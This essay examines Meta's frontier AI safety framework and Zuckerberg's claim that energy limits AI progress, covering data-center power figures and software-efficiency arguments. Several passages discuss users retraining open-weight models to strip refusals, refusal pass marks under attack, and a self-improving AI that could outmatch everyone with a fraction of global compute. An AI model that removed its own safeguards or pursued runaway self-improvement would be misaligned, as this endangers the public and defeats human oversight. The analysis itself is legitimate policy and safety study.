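The new wording looks much weaker, since Meta dropped both "Stop" and "Do not release". The change matters more at the critical threshold, where Meta had promised to halt development while it looked for mitigations and may now continue if it judges the risk acceptable. At the high threshold the difference may be small, because under the 2025 version Meta already had to reduce the risk to moderate, and it could then presumably release the model.

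Meta made the rules stricter in other ways. A model can now reach the high threshold by being "a material factor" in a scenario. Meta also changed the target in one hacking scenario. In 2025 it was a fully patched network with the best available security, and now it is one with typical security, which a less capable model could break into.

The 2026 version also makes it clearer who is responsible, but the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, both approves deployment and supervises the director who assesses the risk. In August Zuckerberg wrote that no one person should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. This would give people outside management a formal say, but he also acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so the board would be checking the person who controls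 it.

### Which comparison, and which attacker?

Meta's framework (2025) measured a model's risk against what people could do without it, counting an outcome only if nobody could already achieve it with "existing tools and resources". It defined an uplift study as an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, compared with a group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. By this measure, a new model that was no more helpful than existing ones would add no risk.

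That is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But if several companies each release a model slightly better than the last, each release could pass even when the total increase is large.

Meta partly corrected this in 2026. It now asks whether people could achieve an outcome without general-purpose AI, so a danger still counts even if earlier releases already posed it. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group still uses existing AI models. A model could therefore look dangerous under one comparison and harmless under the other, and it is unclear which would determine whether Meta releases it.

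The 2026 version addresses Patel's fine-tuning objection more directly. Many of the mitigations Meta listed in 2025, such as misuse filters and blocking certain countries, work only while Meta controls access to the model. The 2026 version requires Meta to consider, before it releases weights, attackers who can change the model through further training. Meta must also train the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

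Meta's example pass marks for biology don't match that standard. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for biological weapons. The pass mark drops to 40% under a typical set of attacks. Meta gives no separate pass mark for retrained models, although retraining is how users remove refusals.

An open model avoids the problem if its abilities are moderate before Meta adds any safeguards, because removing the safeguards then makes little difference. Muse Spark 1.1 may not have met that condition. In its July report, Meta rated the model's loss-of-control abilities as moderate or lower, but credited mitigations with bringing the remaining risk down to that level "across all domains". This suggests that the model's abilities in hacking, biology or chemistry were higher before mitigation.

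Muse Spark Open is a version of the next model, Muse Spark 1.2. In October Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a third name for the company's rules. The announcement included no figures for how much of the model's extra safety training remains after a user retrains it. Meta left detailed results to the model card and a later report. It also recommended a tool for training the model further. If the extra safety training brought Muse Spark Open below the threshold, the objection Zuckerberg accepted in 2024 applies to the release.

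## Energy as the limit on AI progress

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to settle these safety questions. Zuckerberg told Patel that he expected people to have "time to acclimate a bit" because physical limits, above all energy, would slow AI's progress.

Zuckerberg said the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would run short of energy before more spending stopped being worthwhile. He said many data centers then ran on 50 or 100 megawatts (MW), and a big one on perhaps 150. Nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center. He said somebody would, but not "next year". He inferred that AI was unlikely to go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight.

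### What a gigawatt can run

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power, so assume twice that, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. This is a rough allowance and not a measured figure. It gives these results:

- One of Meta's 24,000-chip training clusters would draw about 34 MW.
- The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 490 MW, spread over all its sites.
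- One gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s, or nearly 30 of those clusters.

A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the average draw of the city of San Diego at about 800 MW.

When Zuckerberg said nobody had built a gigawatt data center, Patel asked whether Amazon had, with a 950 MW site. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure what Amazon had done. Patel probably meant a site next to a nuclear power plant. *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, Bye's early 2025 survey of the obstacles, reports that regulators blocked Amazon's attempt to buy a site with a contract for nearly 1 GW from a nuclear plant.

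A power contract sets how much electricity a site may take, but the computers that would use it may arrive years later, or never. Even a finished site may draw less power than is available to it. A single training cluster may use only part of that power, because the owner may divide the site among many jobs and customers. Zuckerberg mixed two of these measures. He first said that nobody had built a gigawatt "single training cluster", then that nobody had built a gigawatt data center, which is easier to build than a cluster of that size.

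### The first gigawatt sites

Epoch AI estimates the power of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its main measure is IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. To include cooling and other overheads, it multiplies this by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. The last column below shows its November 2026 estimates multiplied by those standard factors.

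| Site | AI developer | IT power | With overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic, with Amazon | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW |

Only New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt of IT power, though all three had passed it when overheads are included. The margins are small compared with the uncertainty, since Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW.

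It is also unclear which company reached a gigawatt first. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a news report from early 2026, credited xAI but described a site supported by seven 35 MW gas turbines, which total only 245 MW. In May, Quartz (2026) still listed xAI's Colossus 2 among five gigawatt sites expected to come online during the year. Epoch AI counts the power of the whole facility, including cooling, when it dates a site's first gigawatt. By that measure, Colossus 2 may well have been first, even though New Carlisle leads on IT power.

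Zuckerberg's forecast holds under either measure, since "next year" was 2025 and even the xAI claim dates from early 2026. He was also right that a gigawatt site was only a matter of time, though it may have come sooner than he expected. In about two and a half years, the largest site grew to roughly seven times the 150 MW he had called big.

### Meta's sites in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta was not among the three leaders in November 2026. Its Prometheus site in Ohio was once the largest in the world by computing capacity, according to Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center*, but Epoch AI's ranking implies that by then the site had less IT power than Abilene's 824 MW.

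Meta's larger project is Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Epoch AI expects its first phase to start running in January 2028 and projects about 1,632 MW of IT power when the site is complete. Most of the early electricity will probably come from gas. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta just inked a 20-year deal* (O'Brien, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the utility Entergy was fast-tracking gas-fired plants in Louisiana to prepare for Meta's complex. If Epoch AI's date is right, the first phase will start more than two and a half years after that report, which fits Zuckerberg's warning about lead times.

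The deal in O'Brien's headline was Meta's 20-year agreement with Constellation Energy to support a nuclear plant in Illinois. O'Brien expected nuclear energy to take years to meet the industry's demand. According to Bye, an earlier Meta plan to run a data center on nuclear power had failed after a rare species of bee was found near the site.

In an August 2026 letter published by Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the company builds its own "energy-generating infrastructure" wherever it invests, to keep local electricity prices low. In Louisiana a utility is building the plants, so he may mean that Meta pays for them. Who pays matters to residents because someone would still have to cover the cost of the plants if Meta needed less power than expected.

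### Did energy run short before money?

In April 2024, Zuckerberg indicated that energy was Meta's binding constraint, meaning that more of anything else would not speed up construction. He said the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the power. When Patel suggested that with a trillion dollars the problem would come down to money, Zuckerberg answered that he thought the problem was time.

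Typical costs support him. Epoch AI puts a data center at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Bye cites an estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a gigawatt site. A company that can afford the data center can therefore afford the plant, and would pay well over the usual price for it rather than leave $30 billion of hardware idle.

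Construction and permitting cause the delays. Bye found a new transmission line typically took around ten years, a conventional nuclear plant more than ten, and a large gas plant three to five. A line needs agreement from every landowner on its route, and one between Kansas and Indiana had stalled for over a decade because some of its 1,700 landowners refused. Bye also judged AI chips unlikely to be the main limit by 2030, even though making them required scarce memory chips and specialised factories to join the memory to the processor.

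But companies found ways to shorten the wait for power. xAI installed gas turbines on site and used batteries to smooth peaks in demand. Quartz reported that xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2 to gigawatt scale in 12 months, far less than Bye's estimate for a transmission line. The wait therefore depends partly on how much a company will pay and how much local pollution regulators will accept.

Money was also closer to being a limit than Zuckerberg suggested. By Epoch AI's cost figure, a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $40 billion, the most Meta planned to spend on all its capital projects in 2024. Hyperion's planned 1,632 MW would cost about $72 billion. Companies spread such costs over several years, but Meta could not have paid for many gigawatts of capacity at once, even with unlimited electricity.

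Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, notes that in late 2022 Meta scrapped facilities it was already developing so it could redesign them for AI. This also delayed the company's construction, for a reason unrelated to electricity.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner and points to several limits. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that roughly 40–50% of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays, partly because of equipment shortages. Those shortages could support Zuckerberg's ranking if the missing equipment is turbines or transformers, but not if it is computing hardware. In August Zuckerberg still treated energy as one of the main limits. He wrote that America and its allies led in chip design but lagged in building energy capacity, and that countries like China were adding more than a gigawatt of nuclear power every other week. He cited no source for that rate, which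 would be at least 26 GW a year, and he was asking the government to make building easier.

The same letter mentions a shortage of electricians and carpenters and has several paragraphs on winning over the towns where Meta builds. Zuckerberg wrote that teachers in Richland Parish received a $50,000 bonus because Meta's investment had raised tax revenue. He evidently thinks local opposition can delay a project too. Energy remains a serious limit in the United States, but it is hard to show that it is still the first limit a company reaches.

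### Spreading the work over several sites

Patel pointed out that a company might not need one giant site if it could divide training among several. Zuckerberg called this "a big question". During training, thousands of chips each work on part of the problem and must constantly combine their results, so slow connections leave them idle. Bye reports that buildings within about 20 miles of each other can work as one cluster, and that researchers were trying to make longer distances practical.

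Zuckerberg then suggested that more of what people call training could come to consist of running a finished model to generate synthetic data, meaning text written by a model for use in training. He counted that as inference. Copies of a model can write separate batches of text without exchanging data with each other, so they can run wherever there is spare power and send back only the results.

If much of the work takes this form, a company could use ten 100 MW sites for a large part of what would otherwise need a gigawatt in one place. The company would still need the electricity, but it would avoid the difficulty of supplying it all to a single site. The size of its largest data center would also be a poorer measure of how much AI it can build.

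### What energy does not limit

Zuckerberg's argument against an overnight jump seems to run as follows: smarter models need more computation, computation needs energy, and new energy supplies take years to build. The weak point is the assumption that smarter models always need more computation, because people keep finding better ways to use what they have. A simple way to write this is:

effective computation = power × time × calculations per unit of energy × efficiency of the method

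An energy shortage limits only one factor in AI progress, the power supply. Better chips do more calculations per unit of energy, and better data and training methods get more ability out of each calculation. Doubling either the calculations per unit of energy or the ability gained from each calculation has the same effect as doubling the power supply.

Because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 nearly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Meta could produce an answer of similar quality with about a ninth of the computation.

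Patel and Jerry Han later measured gains of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), training small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, nearly doubling every year with no additional energy. However, their largest training runs used about four million times less computation than Llama 3's 405B, and the gains may differ at full scale.

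Progress of this sort can also come suddenly, as it did in February 2026 without a comparable jump in the world's electricity supply. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures for 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

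OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts that, but points out that OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their loss barely changed. Most of those gains came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) also warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. AI as a whole therefore did not necessarily start improving seven times as fast.

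There is also an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had already accumulated. If so, the jump depended on years of slow physical construction, which supports Zuckerberg's argument. But it also reveals a gap in that argument, because energy limits how quickly companies can accumulate chips but may not limit how suddenly they can make better use of the chips they already have.

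Zuckerberg seems to have accepted much of this by August 2026. He wrote that a self-improving AI could theoretically get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt", and that a system with a fraction of the world's computing power might then outmatch everyone else combined. If intelligence rises in proportion to effective computation, about 1% of the world's computing power would be enough. The runaway case he described could happen without new power plants, although in 2024 he had cited limits on chips and energy as reasons to think such a case unlikely.

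### The best case for his 2024 view

Researchers usually find better methods by running experiments on chips. If efficiency gains depend on a growing supply of computing power, then energy limits those gains too, though less directly.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI that does all the research could keep improving its own software while the hardware stays fixed. The answer depends on *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1, a 10% increase in effort raises efficiency by more than 10%. More efficient AI can do more research, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. If *r* is below 1, the rounds shrink and progress slows.

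Past experience could make *r* look too high, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the design while its runs are small and measures the benefit after adding far more chips, it will credit the design with a gain that also depended on the extra chips. With a fixed supply of energy and chips, the gain would stay near 1.1 times.

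This is a good reason to expect slower progress than past trends suggest, but Davidson thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare their methods every few months, before their training runs have grown much. In another of his invented examples, correcting for the extra hardware lowers a year's gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

Training also takes time. The post by gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, so even a much better method would not produce a new leading model immediately. But this delay shrinks as methods become more efficient, and a hundredfold gain would let a company repeat a 100-day run in a day.

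Zuckerberg's claim about an "overnight" jump is probably right if read literally. In Davidson's illustration, when *r* is above the threshold, progress takes off about five to eight months after AI takes over the research. A gas plant takes at least three years to build, so the whole jump could happen using existing power stations.
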